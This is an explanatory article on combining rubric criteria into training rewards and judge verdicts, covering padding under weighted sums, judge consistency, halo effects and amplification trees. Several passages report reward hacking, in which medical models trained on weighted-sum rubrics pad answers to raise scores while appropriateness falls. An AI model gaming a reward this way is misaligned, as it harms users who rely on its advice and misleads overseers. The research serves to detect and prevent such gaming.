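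The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The ICLR conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rubric method improved on a direct rating without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The 2025 preprint reported 28% and 13%.

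Implicit aggregation still scores slightly higher than explicit aggregation in the conference version. Papernotes' *Rubrics as Rewards*, a summary of that version, gives scores of 31.2 and 29.7 on HealthBench, and 37.6 and 36.9 on GPQA-Diamond. These numbers may be unreliable, because the summary's score of 25.5 for a direct rating would make the HealthBench improvement 22% instead of 31%. In the preprint, the gap depended heavily on which model wrote the rubrics. Implicit aggregation led on HealthBench by about 2 points with GPT-4o's rubrics and by more than 5 with o3-mini's.

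Gunjal and colleagues think a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can. Training on a weighted sum did slightly worse on HealthBench, even though HealthBench itself scores responses with a weighted sum. In a separate test of implicit aggregation, though, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the HealthBench score only from 37.2% to 38.8%. The judge may have weighted the criteria in its own way, or the labels may not have mattered much for these prompts.

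### How weighted sums encourage padding

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether compensation leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to increase its reward without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on rubrics for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. They measured the medical models on coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each conversation, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is scored on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states the need for emergency care. The AI judge that scored both was a different model from the one that supplied the training rewards.

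The table shows results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs per method.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
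| Original criteria with one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long answer. Using the same criteria in groups or for one overall rating recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. Changing the weights didn't help, and neither did making the answers 42% shorter, so length alone doesn't explain the problem.

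Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion prohibited it. When the original criteria were grouped, mentioning an item no longer raised the reward. With the rewritten groups and their failure clauses, recommending the unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. An overseer could use edits like these to check a reward without training a model on it.

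All-or-nothing groups discourage padding because the value of meeting one criterion depends on the others. Suppose four equally weighted criteria make up half of a rubric. Under a weighted sum, a response gains 0.125 by meeting any one of them. In an all-or-nothing group, it gains 0.5 if it already meets the other three and nothing if it doesn't. If the model meets each of the other three 90% of the time, independently, meeting the fourth adds 0.36 on average, compared with about 0.01 if it meets each of them 30% of the time. The model therefore gains little from meeting easy criteria in a group it usually fails.

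None of the alternatives brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes that model's high appropriateness score to cautious answers that leave out much of what the other criteria require. The grouped reward still adds scores across groups, and training on it produced answers more than three times as long as the originals.

Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or using one overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The science criteria usually required a real derivation, so a model could not meet them just by mentioning a term. It could still raise its score by adding correct material that nobody had requested.

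*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, also compares explicit and implicit aggregation in medical training, but which scores higher depends on how the test treats long answers. The table gives scores on a difficult subset of HealthBench and on a version built from conversations with clinicians.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
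| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

By the end of training, responses met 90% of the positive criteria under explicit aggregation and 73% under implicit aggregation, but the explicitly trained model's answers were about twice as long. The report suggests that a judge giving one overall rating eventually stops raising it as a response meets more criteria, whereas a sum increases with each one. NAVER therefore chose implicit aggregation for this stage of training.

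Explicit aggregation led on the unadjusted HealthBench tests here, but it had lower coverage than implicit aggregation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The experiments used models of very different sizes, different judges and different parts of HealthBench, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. NAVER also trained most of its configurations only once, although the gaps in the length-adjusted scores are large.

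### The cost of all-or-nothing rewards

Strict rules give a model less to learn from. If each response has a 2% chance of meeting every criterion in a rubric, there is an 85% chance that all eight responses to a prompt will fail and get a reward of zero, even if some are much better than others. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore recommends keeping partial credit and giving different rewards to responses of different quality.

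*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found this problem when it put all the criteria into a single group. In about two-thirds of the sets of responses, every response got the same reward. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 when the criteria were split into several groups, and appropriateness was the same. Grading each group on a four-level scale worked about as well as a strict yes or no, so the improvement over the weighted sum doesn't seem to depend on requiring every criterion in a group to be met. Judging related criteria together may be enough.

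A developer who wants a true veto on principle may still need to accept slower learning. If an assistant must never deceive users, a reward that gives partial credit to a mostly honest answer would implement a different rule.

### Equal weights without equal influence

A judge can also score its confidence that a response meets a criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that with such scores, equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. They define a criterion's *gain*, Δₖ, as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. A criterion with weight wₖ has an effective weight of wₖΔₖ.

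Suppose the gains on three equally weighted criteria are 30 for correct format, 10 for honesty and 10 for kindness, because the judge is much more confident about format. A response that is honest and kind but badly formatted gets 20 points before averaging, while one that only has the right format gets 30. This is a version of the problem of comparing scores across criteria, except that here the judge's confidence determines how much each criterion counts relative to the others, without anyone having chosen it.

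Fan and colleagues split the reward difference between two responses into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Bᵢⱼ + Gᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼ

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it favours the response that meets more criteria. G is the effect of the unequal gains, and E is the effect of the judge's deviations from its usual scores. In the example, B is 5.6 in favour of the honest and kind response, G is −8.9 and E is zero, so the difference is −3.3. With Mistral-7B as the judge, raw scores ranked pairs correctly 99% of the time when G was positive and 86% when it was negative.

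Making all the gains equal seems like the obvious solution, but it reduced the share of response groups in exactly the right order from 75% to 70%, even with the correct answers available for the adjustment. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Fan and colleagues had more success by limiting extreme scores to a range calculated separately for each group of responses. Two judges put the following shares of groups in the right order:

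| Scores used | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75% | 85% | 15% | 37% |
| Yes or no | 31% | 63% | 2% | 17% |
| Probabilities | 75% | 85% | 13% | 36% |
| Limited to a range | 77% | 85% | 16% | 42% |

Yes-or-no scores did badly partly because they produce many ties, which count as mistakes when one response should rank higher. The scoring method also affected training. A version of Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, and 52.2 after training on limited scores.

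In these ranking tests, the correct order depends only on how many criteria each response meets. The tests therefore measure how well a method recovers that count from a judge's imperfect scores, but not whether counting all criteria equally is a good measure of quality. The rubrics' official importance weights improved the ranking in only four of ten comparisons, which is unsurprising because the correct ranking ignores importance.

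### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* instead adjusts the weights to reflect how sure the judge is. It asks the judge about each criterion in six equivalent wordings and takes the majority answer. It then compares the disagreement among the six answers with that in about 2,000 earlier verdicts whose correct answers are known. The weight is roughly the share of those earlier verdicts that were at least as far from the correct answer as this one would be if its majority answer were right. Under the method's assumptions, the chance that a verdict is correct but gets a weight of α or less is at most α.

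In one example, an anxious user asks for help with an interview. A warm answer meets three of five criteria. A curt answer meets four, but only because the judge wrongly credits it with an empathetic tone. The two answers would tie if that doubtful verdict were ignored, so it alone determines which answer scores higher.

The method improved agreement with human preferences on five benchmarks and gave better results in training. Simpler ways of discounting doubtful verdicts had mixed results. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, weighting verdicts by agreement among repeated answers raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.1% on a test of precise instructions but lowered it from 72.9% to 71.1% on another benchmark.

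On value-laden tasks, weighting criteria by judges' certainty can change the trade-off the developer chose. Judges tend to be less certain about tone and helpfulness than about format or length, so tone and helpfulness will tend to lose influence. That makes sense if the uncertainty is only a measurement problem, but if kindness matters as much as accuracy, it still matters when a judge finds it hard to recognise.

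*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also lets weights vary. It uses a statistical method from educational testing, treating criteria like exam questions that are more informative at some levels of ability than at others. A basic criterion might separate poor responses from average ones but do little to distinguish two excellent ones, so the best relative weights depend on the quality of the response. Qwen3.5-4B trained with this method produced responses that met more criteria than when trained with ordinary GRPO. However, the method estimates only one underlying quality, and a rubric that trades honesty against kindness may need more than one.

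### Why some experiments find little effect

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Structure to Validity* that the aggregation method hardly mattered when they held the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. Their simplest method weighted each criterion by its importance. Others combined the criteria in stages, following a tree of broader categories, or used an automatic weighting scheme. With one judge, the simplest method picked the better of two responses 73.2% of the time and the others 72.2–72.6%. With another judge, the figures were 73.0% and 71.3–73.3%.

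All of these methods are weighted averages, including the tree, which only changes the weights. If safety makes up half the total and a criterion makes up a fifth of safety, that criterion makes up a tenth of the total. Qian and colleagues didn't test all-or-nothing groups, vetoes or overall ratings. Their result therefore fits with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where changing the weights made almost no difference but judging criteria together did.

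They also compared responses that already existed. The better response in an ordinary pair often does better on many criteria, so most reasonable weights produce the same winner. Training gives a model repeated chances to find responses that the rules rank differently. In a separate set of runs for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the appropriateness score of a model trained on the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, while that of a model trained on rewritten groups was still at 50.3. A rule that works well for choosing between existing responses can therefore be a poor training reward.

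The experiments also measure success differently. Fan and colleagues count satisfied criteria, Qian and colleagues use preferences between responses, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* relies on physicians' views of what matters most in each case. A standard that adds up points will tend to favour rewards that do the same. For value-laden tasks, choosing the standard already involves deciding how much strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. For example, developers may disagree about whether a model that learns to make up for small inaccuracies with kindness is reward hacking or behaving as intended.

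## Whether judges' overall verdicts follow from their verdicts on the parts

Suppose rater B in the care-home example finds the advice accurate but pushy and still calls it acceptable, although the instructions required advice to be accurate and not pushy. The theory of judgment aggregation assumes that raters don't contradict themselves like this. If real raters often do, the accuracy figures for the conclusion-based procedure don't apply, because they were calculated on the assumption that raters derive their overall verdicts from their answers on the parts.

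### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely AI judges' overall verdicts track their verdicts on the parts. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares two models' answers. In a single reply, the judge says which answer is better and by how much on each of five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style), then gives an overall verdict. Each of the six verdicts becomes a score from 1 to 5.

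If the overall verdicts follow from the parts by a fixed rule, a formula should be able to predict them. The researchers fit

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score in comparison i, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅ are the scores on the five criteria, and εᵢ is whatever the formula misses. The weights β are the ones that fit the judge's verdicts best, so a judge who thinks style matters more than correctness loses nothing by it. Another version of the formula adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair, which allows one criterion to matter more when another is low. The share of the variation in overall scores that a formula explains is

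R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted score and ō is the average. *Schematic adherence* is the higher of the two formulas' R² values. At 1, a formula reproduces every overall verdict from the criterion scores. At 0, it does no better than guessing the average each time.

| Judge | Explained by a weighted sum | Explained with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
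| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they receive. But some of the gap may instead arise because the prompt tells the judge to think about how much each criterion matters for the task at hand. Suppose a judge counts only correctness on half the questions and only style on the other half, and the two scores are unrelated and equally spread out. Every overall verdict then follows from the parts, but the best single formula gives each criterion a weight of one half and explains only 50% of the variation.

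They also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which limits how much of the gap this explanation can account for. If correctness and style were that closely related in individual comparisons, the formula would explain about 97% of the same judge's verdicts, since it would hardly matter which criterion the judge used. So either the criteria differ much more in individual comparisons than the rank correlations suggest, or most of the gap has another cause.

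Technical failures are one possible explanation. When the researchers' software couldn't find a verdict in a judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion verdicts in the settings without reasoning, compared with less than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. But if a judge otherwise followed a weighted sum exactly, replacing its criterion scores with ties at that rate would leave only about 15% of the variation unexplained, far less than 90%.

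These judges are old. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and the models in the table differ so much from one another that none of the figures may hold for current models. More recent studies have mostly measured other things. The closest is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which had 11 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, score Brazilian practice exam essays in two ways. The judges either scored five competencies out of 200 each, for a total out of 1,000, or gave one overall score out of 1,000. Switching between the two moved some judges' average scores by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores (roughly 140 points) in one direction, and others' by up to 0.41 (roughly 75 points) in the other.

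Schematic adherence can't detect a shift like this. If a judge's overall score is always 140 points below the sum of its scores on the parts, the constant β₀ accounts for the difference and R² is 1. The shift would still matter to an overseer with a pass mark, because the sum of an essay's part scores could be above the mark while its overall score is below it.

### Halo effects

A judge's general impression of an output may influence the score they give it on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the *halo effect* in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than the qualities plausibly could be.

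The theory assumes that judges reason from the parts to the overall verdict, but under a strong halo effect they reason the other way. Schematic adherence can't detect this either. A judge who likes a reply and marks it up on everything will score close to 1, just like a judge who checks each criterion carefully and adds up the results. In the care-home example, a rater who likes the warm tone of the advice might answer yes on accuracy without checking the cost figure. If several raters do this, an overseer who pools their answers on each criterion is counting general impressions, and the findings on the parts are of little use as feedback.

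High correlations between criteria don't prove a halo, because a good answer is often good in several ways. Sunkavalli tries to separate the two with a statistical model that estimates the quality of each essay, the strictness of each judge and the difficulty of each criterion. The halo is the correlation that remains between a judge's scores on different criteria after subtracting what the model predicts. This is how AI judges compared with the two trained people who had scored each of two sets of American school essays:

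| | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. However, the measure is sensitive to how the statistical model is fitted. When the model included only these human raters, their figures fell to between 0 and 0.26. In the study's original comparison, which used different exams for people and AI judges, the judges had appeared at least as susceptible as people. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

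One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge never sees its other scores. In a test of six inexpensive judges on 125 essays, this reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

Less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared showing a judge one criterion at a time with showing it the whole rubric and asking for a separate verdict on each criterion. They used nine collections of outputs that people had already judged, including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and chatbot conversations. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and each gave about 5,000 verdicts.

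Three judges and nine collections make 27 comparisons, and accuracy clearly differed in only four:

| Judge | Outputs | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Learners' essays | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini | Learners' essays | 30% | 36% |
| Luna | Long answers to questions | 72% | 66% |
| Gemini | Assistant replies | 55% | 50% |

Only the two results on essays remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and both favour judging with the whole rubric at once. This is some evidence against the common advice to judge criteria separately, and doing so also cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much here.

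Some of the judges' verdicts changed between the two conditions, but they did not reliably improve. Luna gave a different verdict 24% of the time, DeepSeek 23% and Gemini 12%. Some of this is randomness, since repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample of outputs changed 14%, 12% and 7% of verdicts, respectively. The remaining difference may partly come from changes to the models, because the two runs were eight days apart.

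Average accuracy can also change little while accuracy on particular criteria changes a lot. When Luna was given the whole rubric for learners' essays, its accuracy on syntax rose from 13% to 31%, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 45% to 33%. An overseer who weights cohesion heavily could therefore get a less reliable total from the condition with the higher average accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch never asked for an overall verdict, so their results concern how judges assess the parts, not how they combine them. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting an overall score. Older judges, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, either gave one score for the whole text or scored several traits separately, and a formula combined the trait scores. The paper measured how well each method agreed with people's overall scores, on a scale where 0 is chance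 and 1 is perfect agreement.

On essays, all four judges agreed better with people when they scored the traits separately. GPT-4o-mini's agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.56. On summaries, three of the four agreed better with people when they gave a single overall score, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell from 0.33 to 0.09 when it scored traits. This may be because essay graders learn to look for the traits in the rubric, while people comparing summaries react to things that a list of traits doesn't capture well.

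The formula used to combine the answers also matters. Hong and colleagues' method has the judge answer a fixed checklist and cite evidence, then fits a formula to 200 texts that people have scored. With it, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.71 on essays and 0.40 on summaries. The checklist and evidence contributed to the improvement along with the formula, but a judge's answers on the parts can evidently predict people's overall verdicts better than the judge's own overall verdict does.

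### What studies of human judgment found

Psychologists have compared people with formulas for much longer. In *mechanical* combination, a fixed formula turns separate pieces of information into a prediction, while in *holistic* combination a person considers all the information and reaches an overall judgment. Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons in 1954, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend, and found that the formulas almost always did at least as well as the experts.

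Later reviews with more data reached similar conclusions. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%, with little difference in the rest. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined studies of hiring and university admissions. Mechanical predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with actual performance, compared with 0.28 for holistic predictions, even when the people making the holistic ones knew the job and organisation well.

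These results show that people combine information badly, but not why. A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg comes closer to an answer because it used much the same regression as schematic adherence. Twenty-nine clinicians had read the personality-test scores of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's judgments, without using the true diagnoses, and then used the formula's predictions in place of those judgments. The formulas' average correlation with the true diagnoses was 0.31, slightly better than the clinicians' 0.28. So the part of a clinician's judgment that the formula didn't capture made the judgment worse on average. The clinicians seem to have had sensible rules but applied them inconsistently.

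Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test scores, so they couldn't have noticed anything important that the formula lacked. Meehl recognised that in ordinary life people sometimes do. In one of his examples, a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Meehl worried that experts think they have found such exceptions far more often than they really have.

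Researchers who study essay marking also distinguish consistency from correctness. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that they can make marking more consistent, especially if they have separate criteria, fit the topic and come with examples or training. But the review also found that using a rubric doesn't by itself make the marks a valid measure of what students can do.

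People can follow a scoring rule very closely when the task suits it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, studied 1,240 chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked both on individual criteria and overall. For three of the four exam questions, a weighted sum of the criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the overall marks. The fitted weights were close to whole numbers, so the teaching assistants had probably added up points. Their schematic adherence was far higher than any of the AI judges', but the criteria on these questions were facts and arguments that an answer either contained or didn't.

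Peer review is closer to oversight that involves value judgments. Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia studied 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. Reviewers scored each paper on originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, and gave an overall recommendation. Different reviewers combined the criteria differently, so a paper's acceptance could depend on whether its reviewers happened to value novelty or thorough experiments.

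The researchers looked for one rule f that would represent the reviewers as a group. They required only that a higher score on a criterion never lower the result, and chose the rule that minimised

Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

where xᵢ is the list of criterion scores in review i and yᵢ is that reviewer's overall recommendation. Within a broad family of ways to measure the error, they proved that only this one respects unanimous recommendations, never ranks a paper below another that its reviewers clearly liked less, and gives reviewers no reason to misreport their recommendations. If the conference had accepted the same number of papers by this rule, about 79% of its choices would have been the same.

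Reviewers disagree about how verdicts on the parts should determine the overall verdict, so a single formula fitted to many reviewers will leave some variation unexplained even if each one is perfectly consistent. To check consistency, an overseer needs to fit a separate formula to each reviewer, as Feuer and colleagues did with their judges.

### Inconsistent judges and incomplete criteria

When a judge's overall verdict doesn't follow from its answers on the parts, the judge may be inconsistent, or the list of criteria may omit something the judge is right to count. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adopts the first interpretation. It treats the variation that the criteria can't explain as the judge's implicit bias and measures it as √(1 − R²), which is about 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for the worst DeepSeek setting.

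But suppose the care-home advice is accurate, leaves the decision to the user, and suggests not telling the parent about the move until the day it happens. It meets both criteria, but a thoughtful rater would still reject it. In a regression, this rejection would appear as unexplained variation, just as a random one would. The fault lies with the rubric, which has a criterion for the user's autonomy but none for the parent's.

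A Polish study of an exam for members of a public-procurement appeals board may be an example. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, an AI judge given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. The written criteria may not have conveyed how much a fundamental error should count, but the AI judge may also have missed errors that the criteria covered, since the committee was grading the same exam.

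A small pilot in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is similarly hard to interpret. The paper studies AI agents that make decisions from other agents' reports, and one of its tests imitates peer review at a machine-learning conference. Three vague reviews take one side on a submission, and one detailed review takes the other. Two annotators read four submissions and checked the dissenting reviewer's four main points and four points from one majority reviewer, without knowing which side each point came from. They also judged which side was better grounded as a whole.

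| | Dissenter's points rated accurate | Majority reviewer's points rated accurate | Papers on which the majority side was better grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 13 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Annotator 2 | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 3 of 4 |

Both annotators favoured the dissenter on individual points but the majority overall. The number of reviewers on each side may have swayed them. But they had checked only one of the three majority reviews, and the other two may have contained better points. A review also needs more than accuracy to be well grounded, because a reviewer can be right about several details and wrong about whether they matter. The pilot covered four papers, and the annotators gave the same rating to only 14 of 32 points, so it can't show which explanation is right or how common the pattern is.

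Asking the same judge again helps an overseer identify random inconsistency, since a verdict that changes between attempts can't reflect a settled reason. A stable verdict is less informative, because a bias can be stable too. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging repeated scores made them more consistent but no closer to the human scores.

Where outcomes are available, the overseer can repeat Goldberg's test by checking whether the fitted formula or the judge's actual verdicts predict them better. If the verdicts predict better, the criteria are probably missing something. The test doesn't work for questions that have no outcome to check against, such as whether advice shows enough respect for a parent.

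The overseer can then ask the judge why its overall verdict departed from its answers on the parts, write the reason down as a new criterion, and have other raters apply it without seeing the original verdicts. If the new criterion explains much of the remaining variation, the judge was probably following a rule that the rubric didn't contain. That rule might be "do not help the user to deceive the parent" or "longer answers are better". Either could improve the fit equally well, so the overseer still has to decide whether the judge was right to use it.

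## Combining answers through the trees of amplification and debate

Each rater on a panel reviewing the care-home advice can judge the whole as well as the parts. In amplification and debate, different people or copies of a model usually answer different sub-questions, so there may be nobody who has judged the whole. These schemes are therefore premise-based, and an overseer has no overall verdicts to tally as a check.

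### Specialists who each decide one part

In *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), List calls the simplest arrangement of this kind the *distributed premise-based procedure*. The group divides into subgroups, each subgroup decides one premise by majority, and the connecting rule turns the results into an overall verdict. This gives up anonymity as well as systematicity, because the verdict now depends on which person holds which view.

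Suppose one of the three care-home raters judges only accuracy and another judges only autonomy. If B judges accuracy and C judges autonomy, both say yes and the advice passes, but if they swap, both say no. Three of the six possible assignments lead to acceptance and three to rejection, even though the raters' views are the same in all of them.

Dividing the work can still make a group more accurate. Specialists may become better at their own question, but fewer people then vote on it, so each majority corrects fewer mistakes. List calculates how accurate specialists must be to make up for this:

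| Accuracy without specialising | Accuracy needed with 2 premises, 50 people | Accuracy needed with 4 premises, 52 people |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 53% | 54% |
| 60% | 64% | 69% |
| 75% | 83% | 91% |

The required improvement is small for weak raters and large for good ones. In a very small group, a specialist may have to work alone. The specialist would then need to be right more than 78% of the time to beat a majority of three raters who are each right 70% of the time.

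This argument assumes that somebody can become more reliable on each premise. In *Collective Wisdom*, List retells an example from the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 where that is doubtful. The Assembly had to decide whether to create a two-chamber parliament, which depended on whether stabilising the regime was desirable and whether a second chamber would stabilise it. Reactionaries thought it would but didn't want stability. Radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. Only the moderates said yes to both, and the proposal failed.

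Constitutional experts would have been the natural people to judge the effects of a second chamber, but it is much less clear who should have decided whether stability was desirable. The reactionaries would have said no, and either of the other groups would have said yes. An overseer could avoid having to choose a group by sending the factual sub-questions to specialists and the value questions to everyone.

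### One amplification tree, step by step

Christiano and colleagues illustrate amplification with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose the designs are a tram line and a bus network. A person asks three sub-questions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Separate copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers.

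Each sub-question can be split in the same way. The question about usefulness leads to questions about who benefits and how many people will travel, and the question about cost leads to construction and maintenance. Suppose the answers at the bottom of the tree are these:

| | Tram | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers per day | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| Isolated housing estates served | 0 | 3 |
| Construction cost | €600 million | €200 million |
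| Running cost per year | €10 million | €30 million |

Whoever combines the answers about usefulness must decide whether 8,000 extra passengers matter more than three isolated estates. Whoever combines the costs must decide how much to discount future spending. Over 30 years without discounting, the tram costs €900 million and the buses €1,100 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the tram costs about €754 million and the buses €661 million. Discounting also comes up in the tree that Christiano and colleagues sketch, where one of the smallest questions, three levels down under "cost", is about "our intrinsic time preferences".

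The person at the top may see none of this. If the lower answers favour passenger numbers and ignore discounting, the person is told that the tram is both more useful and cheaper. If they favour the estates and discount at 5%, the person is told that the buses are both more useful and cheaper. Either way, one design seems better on both counts, so the person has no reason to think that the choice depended on anyone's values. The person has to weigh usefulness against cost only when the sub-answers conflict, for instance when the tram is more useful but the buses are cheaper.

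Someone must therefore make a small holistic judgment wherever answers come together, because no fixed connecting rule determines how to combine usefulness, cost and risk. Christiano and colleagues say that this step requires value judgments, for example about which risks are acceptable, and they hope that the model will learn those judgments along with everything else. In their design, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then does most of that work. If it learns from one person, that person's priorities affect the whole tree. If it learns from many people, it might combine the answers about usefulness as one person would and those about cost as another would, and reach a verdict that neither would endorse.

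Longer answers would help, because the copy that compares the costs could report both totals and the discount rate behind each. Short answers make the work easier to automate and reduce some security risks, but in a 2018 presentation Ought expected the right amount of detail to pass between the parts of a tree to be at least slightly more than in its own one- or two-sentence examples. In Ought's version, a different person handles each sub-question in an isolated workspace, for perhaps 15 minutes. This makes all the reasoning explicit, but Ought saw a difficulty with problems that people normally solve using concepts built up over a long time. A sense of what a neighbourhood needs may be one of those concepts.

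The trained model doesn't have to reason the way the tree does. Christiano and colleagues use the splitting only to produce training examples, one level at a time, and point out that the model may learn to treat the problem as a whole. An overseer who inspects the tree therefore sees how the developers produced the training signal, which may differ from how the model reaches its answers.

The experiments tested this only on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding distances in a network, and not on questions of value. A hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers.

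### How errors grow with the number of answers

If an overall verdict is right only when all k answers it depends on are right, and each answer is independently right with probability r, the verdict is right with probability rᵏ. For ten answers at 95% each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the verdict to be right 95% of the time, each of the ten answers would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

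The steps that combine answers can fail too. A tree that splits a question into three and each of those into three more has nine answers at the bottom and four steps that combine answers. If all 13 must succeed and each does so 95% of the time, the whole tree succeeds only 51% of the time. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level because a correct answer required several correct answers from the level below.

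Asking each question several times can help a great deal. If three independent answerers each have 95% accuracy, their majority is correct 99.3% of the time, and the majorities on ten questions are all correct 93% of the time. With five answerers per question, all ten majorities are correct 99% of the time.

But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. If they give a shared answer 40% of the time, as in the earlier example of correlated judges, three copies per question raise the chance of ten correct answers from 60% to 78%, and no number of copies can raise it above 82%. Repeating a question also lowers accuracy if the answerers usually get it wrong.

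An overseer can also look for an argument that doesn't need every answer to be correct. If the verdict would stay the same despite any two mistakes among the ten answers, it is right 99% of the time even if each question is asked only once.

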